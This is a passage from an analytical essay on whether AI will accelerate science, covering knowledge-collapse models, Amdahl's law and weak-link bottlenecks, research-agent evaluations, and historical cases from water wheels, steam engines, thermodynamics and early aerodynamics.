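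A community can get trapped if its elasticity of effort, ε, is above 4. This elasticity is the percentage by which people cut their effort when the reward for it falls by 1%. When general knowledge, X, is scarce, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to X², while the effort people choose is proportional to X^(ε/2). Suppose the two are equal and knowledge then halves. The effort needed falls to a quarter of its earlier level. If ε is 2, people still make half their earlier effort, so knowledge recovers. If ε is 6, their effort falls to an eighth, and knowledge keeps shrinking.

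Above that line, a community needs a minimum stock of general knowledge to avoid collapse. More accurate AI advice raises that minimum, and past a certain accuracy no stock is large enough. Below the line there is no such minimum. More accurate advice still reduces general knowledge, but the knowledge vanishes only as the advice approaches perfection.

When a trap is possible, the best policy in the model is to suppress AI advice until knowledge has recovered, then permanently cap the accuracy of that advice. Better sharing of what people have learned always helps in the model. But in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues find that AI that does this sharing cannot reliably improve learning if it updates too quickly, and that specialised local systems work better than a single global one.

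### What the collapse model assumes

The model is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show whether any real group of people has an elasticity above 4. That would be a strong response, with people cutting their effort by more than 4% for every 1% fall in its reward. Acemoglu and colleagues note that compulsory training, as in medicine, makes effort less elastic, which may also apply to scientists, who have to train for years.

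In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that everyone in the model is identical and that generations never overlap. Real communities include people who care more about learning than others do, and older people who pass on what they know. Robbins argues that adding an older generation to the model would change its main results about stability.

Science also differs from the model because universities and journals exist partly to reward people for contributing general knowledge, while people in the model get nothing for it. The model describes programmers better. A programmer who fixes a rare bug has little to gain from writing up the solution for strangers, and activity on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow has fallen as programmers have turned to AI. The model applies to research only if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that scientists earn credit for solutions and gain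 understanding as a by-product.

The most important assumption for the long run is that new general knowledge comes from people. In the basic model, AI only gives advice about specific cases. In one extension, AI also produces some general knowledge, as it already can in games and formal proofs, where a computer can check the result. Knowledge then never falls to zero, although better advice still reduces human effort.

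That extension keeps AI's contribution fixed while its advice improves. Knowledge in the model has a maximum, because some of it goes out of date in every period. Under the same equation, if people make no effort at all and AI adds 1% of the maximum in each period, the stock of knowledge settles at about 10% of the maximum. It settles at 62% if AI adds an amount equal to the maximum, and at 92% if AI adds ten times as much. So knowledge could collapse if AI gives excellent advice but discovers little, but the model gives no reason to expect this if AI becomes a productive researcher itself.

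### The objection that AI has moved on

A similar objection applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. A commenter on an Effective Altruism Forum repost pointed out that the essay discusses AI much like the language models of July 2025, while the AI leaders whose predictions they dispute are talking about future systems that would be very different. The criticism is fair, because most of the essay is about tools that scientists use, and little of it is about systems that do research themselves.

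Kapoor and Narayanan have since helped to test such systems in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor, Schwartz and colleagues, 2026), which gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. An accompanying essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, explains that the agents proposed some impressive directions but dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. When criticised, they added caveats instead of changing their approach. Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them.

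Other results from late 2026 are also mixed. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. AI does better on shorter tasks. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that agents complete 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours.

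Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan now have a different emphasis from the essay's. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, though they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. But they think how quickly people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than its abilities will.

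Sceptics often say that AI won't cure diseases quickly because clinical trials, not drug discovery, cause the delay. Kapoor and colleagues agree about the delay but ask whether trials could become faster, for instance by doing some of the testing on computers. Their position is closer to the claim that institutions will hold back the gains from AI than to the claim that AI will slow science down. It's compatible with the 2025 essay, which also argued for institutional reform, but it puts much more weight on what AI could achieve if the reforms happen.

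### If AI became the better researcher

If AI became better than people at every part of research, including choosing questions and building theories, the shortage of attention would mostly disappear, because AI could read everything. The shortage would remain wherever people still decided what to fund or which experiments to run, and they would have far more proposals to choose from.

A better AI researcher would make fewer mistakes such as leakage and catch more of them, but mistakes shared across AIs could persist. If thousands of copies of one model have the same blind spot, they may all accept the same wrong result, which could spread widely before anyone discovers the problem in a field where experiments take years. An AI that is better at building theories would also replace wrong ones, but wrong theories would stay protected from replacement if AI became much better at predicting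 than at explaining.

The loss of human understanding would grow, because people would have even less reason to learn what they could already get from AI. This need not slow science if AI also trained its successors, corrected its own errors and found the next problems to work on, because knowledge could then keep growing without human experts. But people would depend on systems that few of them could check, and few could continue the work if those systems failed.

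The risk to scientific progress is greatest while AI still depends on human experts for new ideas and correction. During that period, AI could already be good enough to discourage people from becoming experts. Training a replacement generation of scientists would then take decades, even if everyone agreed it was necessary.

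## The case for a burst of discovery that ends at the slowest step

*Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, by the biologist Ran Blekhman, lists delays in biology research. A grant takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award. Recruiting people for a clinical study takes years. Breeding mice with the right genes takes many months, and for some diseases the animals then have to grow old before researchers can measure anything. AI can search the literature, suggest hypotheses and analyse data, but Blekhman thinks these tasks rarely hold a project up.

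People who expect a temporary burst think that once AI has sped up the rest of research, steps like these will take up most of the time, so the gain in speed will level off. A step that limits the speed of the whole process is called a bottleneck.

### The arithmetic of a slow step

Engineers call the underlying rule Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who described it in 1967. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

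1 / ((1−p) + p/s)

Suppose a project takes 1,000 days and AI makes 90% of the work 100 times faster. Those 900 days shrink to 9, but the other 100 remain, so the project takes 109 days, about 9 times faster than before. Making the AI ten times faster again would save only about 8 more days. Even if the AI did its part instantly, the other work would still take 100 days, so the project can never go more than 10 times faster.

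| Share of the work AI speeds up | Whole project if that share goes 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 times | 1.05 times | 1.05 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

Blekhman uses the 5% row as his example, assuming that reading the literature and forming hypotheses take up 5% of a project. The overall speedup depends much more on the share of the project that AI accelerates than on how much faster AI makes that share.

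In the growth equation, a tenfold speed-up that then stops rising has the same effect as a one-time tenfold rise in research effort. It raises the level of knowledge but not its long-run growth rate. The burst fades because the speed-up reaches its ceiling and each discovery makes the next one harder.

### Weak links

Amdahl's law describes steps that follow one another. Charles Jones has a more general version, which he calls weak links. Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model an economy, including its research, as a set of tasks that are all essential. If Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the amounts of each task that get done, total output is

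Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

σ (sigma) measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another, and weak links mean that σ is below 1. If σ is one half, the formula becomes 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …). Suppose a laboratory has two tasks, producing hypotheses and testing them, each with a value of 2. Its output is then 1. If AI raises the value for hypotheses to a million, output rises only to just under 2, because total output can't exceed the value of the weakest task, which is now testing.

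Jones and Tonetti then ask what happens if machines become infinitely productive at 95% of tasks and people keep the other 5% forever. With their preferred σ of 0.3, output rises to about 3.6 times its old level. After that, it grows only as fast as people improve at the tasks they still do, which they put at 0.5% a year, a judgment based on weak evidence. Growth explodes only if machines take over the remaining tasks as well. In their most extreme scenario, where the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, that happens around 2060. They describe the paper as preliminary.

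There is some evidence that research has weak links. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than one from the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, notes that his computer finishes in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet his own field, economics, has not advanced at anything like that rate. He also cites his earlier work with Ahmadpoor, which studied hundreds of fields of science and technology and found bottlenecks in all of them. In the typical field, they were about as strong as Amdahl's law implies. But that work compared teams of different people, so it is only indirect evidence about machines.

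Benjamin Jones's model also shows why Amdahl's law can underestimate the gain from AI. A laboratory that saves money on one task can spend it on another. Suppose AI and other machines do 90% of what human researchers do now, and do it infinitely well. Only a fifteenth of the original budget went on the remaining tasks, so Amdahl's law gives a fifteenfold gain. But the laboratory can now spend its whole budget on those tasks, which multiplies the gain by fifteen again, to a maximum of 225-fold. If AI takes over only a quarter of the human tasks, the maximum gain is fourfold.

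This works if money can speed up the remaining steps. A laboratory can hire more technicians and keep more mice, but it can't make the mice age faster. Extra money therefore increases the number of projects more than it shortens each one. Running more projects helps a great deal when they are independent, as Amodei thinks most major discoveries in biology are, but much less when each experiment depends on the result of the last.

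### Experiments and trials

Some experiments can go no faster than the living things they study. In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) work out what this means for an imaginary three-year project with 24 months of reading, planning, analysis and writing, and 12 months of laboratory work. Three of the laboratory months are spent waiting for a biological process, such as cells growing or a tumour developing.

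They estimate that current AI could double the speed of everything except the waiting, which would cut the project from 36 months to 19.5. A far more advanced AI might do the desk work 100 times faster and the laboratory work 25 times faster. The project would then take 3.6 months, and 3 of those would be waiting. If only the desk work sped up, the project would still take about 12 months.

The larger figures come from the best results researchers have reported for particular tasks, and may not apply to whole projects. Hebenstreit and colleagues showed these figures to eight senior biomedical researchers, and seven thought the one for carrying out experiments was too high. One mentioned a study that measured an effect three months after treatment, a wait that better AI could not have shortened. Clinical trials can involve much longer waits. A trial that measures five-year survival takes at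 least five years, plus the time to recruit patients.

### Checking results

The mathematician Terence Tao thinks checking ideas is now the main constraint. Speaking to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Terence Tao*, he said that AI has brought the cost of producing ideas "down to almost zero", much as the internet did for the cost of communication. People can now generate thousands of theories about a single problem, some good and many terrible. Scientists can usually agree on the merits of one paper within a few years, but Tao doesn't think they could do so for a thousand new papers a day.

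Tao uses Bode's law, an eighteenth-century formula for the planets' distances from the Sun, to show why checking takes so long. The formula fitted the six planets then known, with a gap between Mars and Jupiter. Astronomers then found Uranus at the distance the formula predicted for the next planet, and later the asteroid Ceres in the gap. But Neptune, discovered in 1846, was far from its predicted distance, and the earlier matches turned out to be a coincidence. Astronomers could not have learned this from more ideas about the six planets, because they needed to find another one.

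Errors also build up over a long piece of work. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) calculates that an AI agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. To keep the chance of an error below 20%, somebody has to check the work about every 22 steps. More reliable agents need fewer checks, but at any given level of reliability, a project twice as long needs twice as many.

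Mathematics is partly an exception. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, note that a proof-checking program takes only seconds to confirm a proof or show where it fails. For a new material, by contrast, a standard computer calculation takes hours and gives only a rough indication of whether the material will be stable. Trying to make the material can take months, and scientists then have to interpret the result. Even in mathematics, a computer can show that a theorem is true without showing that it matters. Tao thinks it often takes decades to find out which ideas are fruitful, because that depends on what other people later do with them.

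### Choosing questions

Bisht and colleagues argue that in the best-known successes of AI agents in science, people still chose the problem, supplied the data and decided what would count as success. Their example is the search for a solid material to carry the charge in a battery. An AI model can propose materials with almost any property its users ask for, but somebody still has to decide whether batteries most need a material that conducts better, stays stable next to the electrodes, or can be made cheaply. If they choose the wrong property, the model will propose materials that have it but don't solve the most important problem.

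More AI systems may not mean a wider choice of questions. When Bisht and colleagues asked 12 leading models from four providers for scientific hypotheses, the models tended to give similar ones.

Liang builds a model around this step. It treats a project as a series of decisions, some of them routine and some novel, meaning that the AI can't tell from what it has learned what its user would want. People have to make the novel decisions. If a project has 1,000 decisions and 10% are novel, people make 100 of them, and if the project doubles in size they make 200. Human effort is

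H = (ν + c) · E

where E is the number of decisions, ν (nu) is the novel share and c is the effort per decision that goes into checking, correcting and dividing up the work. Better AI makes ν and c smaller. But as long as either is above zero, human effort grows in proportion to the size of the project.

Liang admits that this follows almost directly from the assumptions. He points out that if 90% of scientific work is routine, Amdahl's law gives a tenfold speed-up, which matches Amodei's forecast of a century of biology in about ten years. The match is not independent evidence for the forecast, because nobody has measured the 90% figure.

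He also says what would prove the model wrong. An AI that learned during a project could face fewer and fewer novel decisions as it went along, and automatic checking could remove most of the need for inspection. The model would not cover an AI that chose its own goals. Liang thinks new insights have to come one after another, so adding more AIs doesn't help, but he accepts that a single AI thinking 100 times faster than a person could produce a year's worth in a few days.

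### Permission and review

Some delays come from institutions rather than nature. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite studies in which ethics approval took between 50 and 138 days on average. In another study they cite, peer review took 17 weeks, although each reviewer spent only about six hours on a paper per round. Blekhman also points to committees for animal research, safety approvals for work with dangerous microbes, and contracts between universities for sharing data and materials.

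These steps are hard to speed up because they depend on busy people and on institutions responsible for preventing harm. Faster AI doesn't make an ethics committee meet more often, and it may increase the number of proposals the committee has to review. But institutions can change their rules, which makes this the easiest bottleneck to remove. Blekhman wants shorter grant cycles, faster approvals and a different system of peer review. He compares AI with business computers, which produced little measurable gain in productivity until the late 1990s, after firms had reorganised their work around them. His title includes the word "yet" because he is arguing that there will be a delay, which would be a permanent limit only if universities and governments never adapted.

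### Whether the slow steps will stay slow

Amdahl's law is a poor guide to the long run because it treats p, the automated share of the work, as fixed. The maximum speedup is 1/(1−p), so raising p from 90% to 99% increases it from 10 to 100 times, and reaching 99.9% increases it to 1,000 times. If engineers keep automating a constant fraction of the remaining human work, the maximum keeps rising and the burst need not end.

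Much of the disagreement is about how quickly this will happen. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks economists expect less from AI largely because they see weak links as serious constraints. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that Charles Jones assumes a long tail of tasks that are slow to automate, and that a more general AI would take them over sooner. In Jones's fastest scenario, the economy grows by 13% a year in 2040, while Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%.

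One company has already tried to shorten the slow steps. Blekhman describes Capable, a San Francisco start-up that says its laboratory can go from an AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs. To save time, the company built its own animal facility, got its protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Blekhman concludes that the speed came from rebuilding the laboratory rather than from AI. The example also supports the optimists' case, because it shows that people can shorten the slow steps once AI makes it worthwhile. But data from one day of tests can't show whether a drug will help patients years later.

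Better prediction can also remove experiments. Biologists who trust a structure predicted by AlphaFold may not need to measure it. Suppose the 100 slow days in the 1,000-day project are all experiments, and a good model lets the team skip half of them. The project then takes 59 days instead of 109, and the speed-up rises from 9 times to 17. Hebenstreit and colleagues deliberately left such replacements out of their estimates, so their tenfold gain is not an upper limit. A team can safely skip more experiments when its predictions more closely match the outcome that matters, a quality drug researchers call predictive validity.

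Stephen Wolfram, who created the Wolfram Language, argues in *Can AI Solve Science?* that prediction will never replace every experiment. He believes many systems are computationally irreducible, meaning the only way to find out what they will do is to work through every step. He trained a neural network on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton, a row of cells that change according to a fixed rule. The network predicted the simple parts of the pattern well but got the complicated parts only roughly right.

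Results from a single small network are weak evidence of what larger ones could do. Irreducibility rules out shortcuts, but a computer could still work through the steps faster than nature does. Wolfram also thinks that every such system has some predictable aspects, and that science has mostly studied those.

For p to reach 1, AI would have to speed up every step of research, including choosing the question, getting money and permission, running the experiment and deciding whether to believe the result. Institutions would have to accept an AI's judgment without human review. Where the answer depends on a slow natural process, scientists would also need a simulation good enough to replace observing it. Even then, the slowest automated step would limit the overall speed.

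Pure mathematics comes closest to meeting these conditions, since it needs no laboratory and computers can check the proofs. Research on AI itself also takes place on computers, but AI companies use much of their computing power for experiments. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a shortage of computing power, data or human labour could hold that research back, depending on how well one can replace another. Medicine is furthest from meeting the conditions, because regulators would have to approve drugs without first following patients, and they would have good reason to refuse until predictions had proved reliable for years. Discovery could therefore speed up lastingly in some fields and only temporarily in others.

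### Whether discoveries could run out

The burst could also end because there is nothing left to find. Removing bottlenecks would then only bring the end closer.

In a hypothetical field with 1,000 discoveries to make, researchers find 2% of the remaining ones each year. AI then makes them ten times as productive, so they find 20%.

| Year | Discoveries that year without AI | Discoveries that year with AI |
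|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 200 |
| 11 | 16 | 21 |
| 13 | 16 | 14 |
| 26 | 12 | Fewer than 1 |

From the thirteenth year on, the field makes fewer discoveries each year than it would have made without AI. But it hasn't lost anything, since it made the same discoveries earlier and people have had longer to benefit from them.

If discoveries get harder to make but remain possible, enough extra effort can keep progress going. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) accepts that progress in any one field probably slows down eventually because it becomes too expensive. But the paper calls it hard to believe that hundreds of thousands or even millions of artificial researchers would make no difference, and says the growing difficulty may slow progress only slightly.

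Michael Nielsen, a pioneer of quantum computing, doubts that science is close to running out of discoveries. In an interview with Patel, he compared the usual argument that it is to a dessert table at a wedding, where the first guests take the best desserts and latecomers get worse ones. That argument assumes nobody restocks the table, but new fields keep appearing in science. Computer science, for example, grew out of obscure questions in logic and the philosophy of mathematics. When a field is new, 21-year-olds can make major discoveries without first spending decades learning what others have done.

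Deep ideas also lead to others. The theory of universal computers, machines that can run any program, led to public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages, and later to the ideas behind cryptocurrency. Biology also has much left to discover. Scientists know of hundreds of millions of proteins, and they still don't fully understand haemoglobin after tens of thousands of papers. Nielsen expects that nobody will ever explore most possible technologies, because there are too many ways to combine things.

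Nielsen calls his view speculation and instinct, and he accepts that returns do seem to be diminishing. He thinks this may be due to institutions or the limits of human minds more than to the structure of the world. He also points out that the studies that find diminishing returns track one narrow measure at a time, such as the number of transistors on a chip. These measures miss new kinds of progress, like graphics chips that do many calculations at once.

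His examples are better evidence that an enormous number of useful details and combinations remain to be found than that the supply of deep principles is endless. There could be millions of proteins left to study and only a few more ideas as important as natural selection. But people have been bad at guessing when the important ideas would run out, and in 1880 almost nobody could have predicted the field of computer science.

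If Nielsen is right, the length of the burst depends on how quickly new fields open. AI could work through established fields rapidly, but somebody has to notice that a new field exists before an AI can search it. Choosing questions could then become the slowest step in science, even if there were always more to discover.

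## How mills, engines and aircraft moved from trial to theory

Much of the dispute over AI and science is about how far people can get by trial and error before they need a theory. The history of engineering offers some evidence, because water wheels, steam engines and aircraft all worked before anyone could properly explain them. Their builders also left measurements good enough to compare the gains from trial and error with those from theory.

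### Water wheels

Water mills date from the first century BC, and the Domesday Book of 1086 counted 5,624 of them in England. An undershot wheel has flat paddles that dip into a stream, and the current pushes them. An overshot wheel has buckets that fill at the top, so the weight of the water turns it. *From the water wheel to turbines and hydroelectricity* (Viollet, 2017) puts the efficiency of traditional vertical wheels at only 30 to 40%, after many centuries of use.

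In 1704 the French mathematician Antoine Parent calculated the most that an undershot wheel could deliver. A paddle that stands still feels the full force of the stream but does no work. A paddle that moves as fast as the water feels no force at all. The best speed must lie somewhere in between. Parent assumed that the force depends on the square of the difference between the two speeds, so if the water moves at V and the paddle at u, the power is proportional to

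(V − u)² · u

This is greatest when u is a third of V. The force is then (2/3)², or 4/9, of the force on a stationary paddle. Multiplying 4/9 by 1/3 gives 4/27, so on this theory the wheel could use at most about 15% of the stream's power.

The English engineer John Smeaton tested the theory with a model in 1752 and 1753. *An Experimental Enquiry concerning the Natural Powers of Water and Wind*, which he presented to the Royal Society in 1759, describes the model's wheel, which was about two feet across and wound up a cord that lifted a weight. Smeaton kept the water in the tank at a constant level with a hand pump and counted its strokes to measure how much water he used. He measured the friction by finding the weight that would turn the wheel at the same speed without water.

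His method was to change one factor and hold the rest still. In one series he fixed the water level and the sluice opening and changed only the load:

| Load (pounds) | Turns per minute | Load times turns |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 45 | 180 |
| 8 | 30 | 240 |
| 10 | 22 | 220 |
| 11 | 16.5 | 181.5 |
| 12 | Stopped | 0 |

The wheel worked best with a load of eight pounds. Counting the power lost to friction, it used 32% of the water's power. Smeaton then changed the water level or the sluice and repeated the series, 27 times in all. He concluded that a large undershot wheel could deliver about a third of the water's power, more than twice Parent's maximum, when its paddles moved at about two fifths of the water's speed.

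Smeaton also saw that the theory wrongly assumed an open river, where water can escape around the paddle. His wheel ran in a channel, where the water could escape only by moving with the wheel.

The French engineer Jean-Charles Borda corrected the theory in 1767. In a close-fitting channel, all the water strikes one paddle or another, however fast they are moving. The amount of water that strikes each second therefore depends on V, and only the force of each blow depends on V − u. The power is proportional to

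V · (V − u) · u

which is greatest when the paddle moves at half the speed of the water. The wheel then uses half of the stream's power. Smeaton's third is below that limit, as it should be for a real wheel with water leaking past its paddles. His best speeds had actually ranged from about a third of the water's speed to about half, and he had settled on two fifths as a compromise.

The wrong theory persisted for decades after Smeaton's and Borda's work. In the year of Borda's correction, Mallet's *A Memoir concerning the Most Advantageous Construction of Water-Wheels* again put the best speed for small paddles at a third of the water's speed. It appeared in the same journal that had published Smeaton's results eight years earlier. In 1803 the French engineer Lazare Carnot still described two equally natural ways to calculate the force of water on a moving paddle, according to *Travail, force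 vive et fatigue dans l'oeuvre de Daniel Bernoulli* (2013).

Smeaton's experiments were useful long before that argument ended. He found that his overshot wheel delivered about two thirds of the water's power, twice as much as the undershot one, even though the same water fell the same distance. He reasoned that water loses part of its power when it crashes into a paddle. Millers could act on the result without understanding his reasoning, and according to the teaching site MyLearning, mills began to use overshot wheels wherever possible.

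But Smeaton's trials could only find the best way to run the wheels he had built. Borda's analysis showed that flat paddles waste half the power however well the miller runs them, partly because the water strikes them with a shock and partly because it's still moving when it leaves. A wheel that avoided both losses could in principle use nearly all the power. Jean-Victor Poncelet designed an undershot wheel with curved blades, which the water slid up smoothly and left with little speed. The French Academy of Sciences awarded him a prize for it in 1825. Koschnick (2025), in *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?*, traces the design to Borda's theory and gives efficiencies of 60 to 80% for Poncelet's wheel and the best wheels of other kinds.

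The turbine also began on paper. In 1754 the mathematician Leonhard Euler proposed fixed guides to direct water onto a spinning wheel at the best angle. Viollet describes how Claude Burdin tried to make the idea practical in the 1820s, and how his former student Benoît Fourneyron installed the first industrial turbine in 1832. A few years later Fourneyron's turbines ran at about 80% efficiency on falls of more than 100 metres, far too high for any water wheel.

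Koschnick cites the historian Terry Reynolds, who found that early predictions about water wheels were usually wrong but gave engineers definite questions to test. Before that, builders had mostly asked whether a wheel would work better if they changed some part of it. Parent's theory, for example, gave Smeaton specific numbers to check, including the best speed and load.

### Steam engines

Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 pumped water out of a mine near Dudley, in the English Midlands. Steam filled a cylinder beneath a piston. A jet of cold water then condensed the steam, leaving a partial vacuum, and outside air pressure pushed the piston down. The piston pulled one end of a rocking beam, and the other end worked the pump. The Hopkin Thomas Project's *The Newcomen Engine* puts the development time at about fourteen years.

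The engine depended on some recent science. During the seventeenth century, experimenters had found that air has weight and presses on surfaces, and that steam leaves a vacuum when it condenses in a closed vessel. But there was not yet a science of heat. Nobody knew how much work a given amount of heat could do, so nobody could calculate how much coal the engine should need.

Carr (2011), in *Rediscovering Reciprocating Steam*, calculates that early Newcomen engines used about 0.8% of the energy in their coal to raise water. That was no better than Thomas Savery's steam pump of 1698, but Newcomen's engine was more reliable and could drain much deeper mines. Builders put up about a hundred Newcomen engines within twenty years.

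Engineers had built engines for half a century without learning which details mattered. In 1769 Smeaton compared fifteen engines around Newcastle by how much water they raised for each bushel of coal. According to *A treatise on the cornish pumping engine (Appendix G)*, the best raised more than twice as much as the worst. Smeaton then built an experimental engine at his home and made 130 tests, again varying one factor at a time. He optimised the load on the piston, the timing of the valves, the shape of the water nozzle and the type of coal, among other things (Masterton, 2024, *Smeaton vs Watt*). The engine he built at Longbenton in the early 1770s was 25% more efficient than any before it.

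By then James Watt, an instrument maker in Glasgow, had found a much larger improvement. While repairing a model of a Newcomen engine, he noticed how much steam it wasted. The cold water that condensed the steam also chilled the cylinder, so on the next stroke much of the new steam condensed before it could do any work. In 1765 Watt thought of condensing the steam in a separate vessel, which could be kept cold while the cylinder stayed hot.

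| Engine | Share of the coal's energy that went into raising water |
|---|---|
| Newcomen engines, average of Smeaton's survey, 1769 | 0.8% |
| Smeaton's engine at Longbenton, early 1770s | 1.4% |
| Watt's engine at Wheal Butson, 1792 | 4.7% |

These are Carr's figures. They include losses in the boiler and the pump, so they understate how well the engines themselves worked.

Smeaton's method could not have led him to the condenser, because he only adjusted the parts that a Newcomen engine already had, and the condenser was a second vessel. More cold water made a better vacuum but a colder cylinder, and his tests could only find the best compromise between the two. Watt escaped the compromise because he understood why the engine wasted steam. He had no general theory of heat, so the move from trial to theory did not happen all at once. Explaining a single fault in the engine was enough to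 more than triple its efficiency.

The changes that came out of Smeaton's long experiments were useful to mines that couldn't afford to replace an old engine. The treatise on Cornish engines credits the changes with 40 to 50% more work from the same coal. Masterton writes that the experiments "came to nothing" because Watt's engine overtook his so quickly, but that is true only of Smeaton's hopes of selling engines.

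### Carnot's limit and Diesel's engine

In 1824 Lazare Carnot's son, Sadi, asked whether engines could keep improving forever. Engineers could already calculate a water wheel's efficiency from the laws of mechanics, as *Heat, work and subtle fluids* explains, but not a steam engine's. Carnot compared heat passing from a hot boiler to a cold condenser with water falling over a waterfall. In a passage translated in *Which Physical Quantity Deserves the Name "Quantity of Heat"?*, he wrote that "both have a maximum that cannot be exceeded", whatever machine uses the water and whatever substance carries the heat.

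Carnot's argument begins with an ideal engine that wastes nothing. Such an engine could also run backwards, using work to carry heat from the cold side to the hot side. Suppose somebody built a better engine, which got more work from the same heat. Part of that work could drive the ideal engine backwards and return all the heat to the hot side. The rest would be left over, so the pair of engines could produce work forever without fuel. Carnot took this to be impossible. So no engine can do better than the ideal one, and the limit depends only on the temperatures of the hot and cold sides.

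Carnot thought of heat as a fluid that passes through an engine without being used up, which was a mistake. An engine turns some of its heat into work. Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson rebuilt the theory around 1850, and the limit survived. In modern form it is

maximum efficiency = 1 − Tc/Th

where Th is the temperature of the heat source and Tc that of the condenser, both in kelvins, which count up from absolute zero. For steam at 373 K (100 °C) and a condenser at 303 K (30 °C), the limit is 1 − 303/373, or about 19%.

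A designer can learn things from this limit that no series of trials could show. Watt's engine of 1792 reached about a quarter of it, so even a perfect engine working between the same temperatures could do only about four times as well. To go further, engineers would need hotter steam, which at 473 K would raise the limit from 19% to 36%. Cooling the condenser by ten degrees instead would raise it only to 21%, and a condenser can't get much colder than the river that cools it. Replacing steam with alcohol vapour or air would not raise the limit.

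Without the formula, an inventor whose last ten changes had failed could not tell whether the engine was near its limit or whether no one had yet thought of the right change. An inventor whose engine kept improving could not tell how much improvement was left either.

Engineers were slow to use any of this, and Carnot's contemporaries overlooked his book. More than ten years before he published, engineers in Cornwall had started using steam at higher pressure, and so at higher temperature, because they found by trial that it saved coal. Theory later explained why this worked and how much it could improve an engine.

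Rudolf Diesel started from the theory. As a student in Munich he learned how far steam engines fell short of Carnot's limit, and he set out to design an engine that would come closer. That limit rises with the starting temperature, so Diesel planned to compress air until it was hot enough to ignite the fuel without a spark. In the ideal case, compressing air at 300 K to a fifteenth of its volume multiplies its temperature by 15^0.4, or about 3, to nearly 900 K.

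In his 1893 book, Diesel predicted an ideal efficiency of more than 70% for his engine. His first design would have needed pressures that no workshop could contain and would have produced barely enough work to overcome its own friction. He changed the way the fuel burned and lowered the pressure, then spent four years on trials at a factory in Augsburg. In the official tests of 1897, his engine turned about 26% of the fuel's energy into work, well above any steam engine of the time. Theory had given him the principle and a reason to keep going through years of failures, but not a working design.

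### Wings and propellers

When Wilbur and Orville Wright tested a glider in 1901, it produced far less lift than they had calculated. They had used a standard formula:

lift = k · S · V² · C

S is the area of the wing, V is the speed of the air, and C depends on the wing's shape and angle. The constant k sets how hard moving air presses on a surface. Engineers called it Smeaton's coefficient, because the usual value of 0.005 came from a table in his 1759 paper. The Wrights worked out from their own flights that it should be about 0.0033. For a wing of 300 square feet in a 20-mile-an-hour wind, with C at 0.5, the old value gives 300 pounds of lift and the new one 198. Smeaton had been right about water wheels, but people had relied on the wrong value for this coefficient for over a century.

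The wrong constant explained only part of the shortfall, and the Wrights no longer trusted the published tables for C. That autumn they built a wooden wind tunnel six feet long, with balances made from hacksaw blades and bicycle-spoke wire, and tested up to 200 small wings. They varied the wings' curve, outline and ratio of length to width. Long, narrow wings worked much better, so the next glider had a ratio of about six instead of three, and it flew well.

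In early 1903 the Wright brothers used their wind tunnel again to study propellers. They concluded that a propeller is a wing that moves in a circle (*1903 Wright Propellers*), so they could calculate a design from their wing measurements. They made their first powered flights that December.

They did this without a theory of lift, and the best-known theory would have discouraged them. It treats air as separate particles that bounce off the underside of the wing. For a flat wing tilted at 5 degrees, it gives about one thirty-sixth of the lift that later theory gives. As with Parent's water wheel, the calculation was correct, but it started from a wrong assumption about how the fluid moves.

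Martin Kutta in Germany and Nikolai Joukowski in Russia found a better picture between 1902 and 1906. Air moves faster over the top of a wing than underneath it. One can describe this as a steady stream plus a flow that circles around the wing. If Γ (gamma) is the strength of the circling flow and ρ (rho) is the density of the air, the lift on each metre of wing is

lift per metre = ρ · V · Γ

To use this, a designer needs to know Γ. Kutta and Joukowski assumed that the air leaves the sharp rear edge of the wing smoothly, and only one value of Γ allows that. For a flat wing of width c at an angle α (alpha), Γ is π · c · V · sin α. A wing two metres wide, tilted at 5 degrees in a wind of 12 metres per second, would lift nearly 10 kilograms for every metre of its length.

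This theory leaves out friction, and it predicts that a very long wing has no drag at all. Ludwig Prandtl, a German engineer, resolved much of the difficulty in 1904 by showing that friction matters mainly in a thin layer of air next to the surface. By the end of the First World War he had also worked out what happens at the ends of a wing, where air spills around the tips and causes extra drag. For a given lift, speed and wing area, this drag is at least

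a constant / (length of wing ÷ width of wing)

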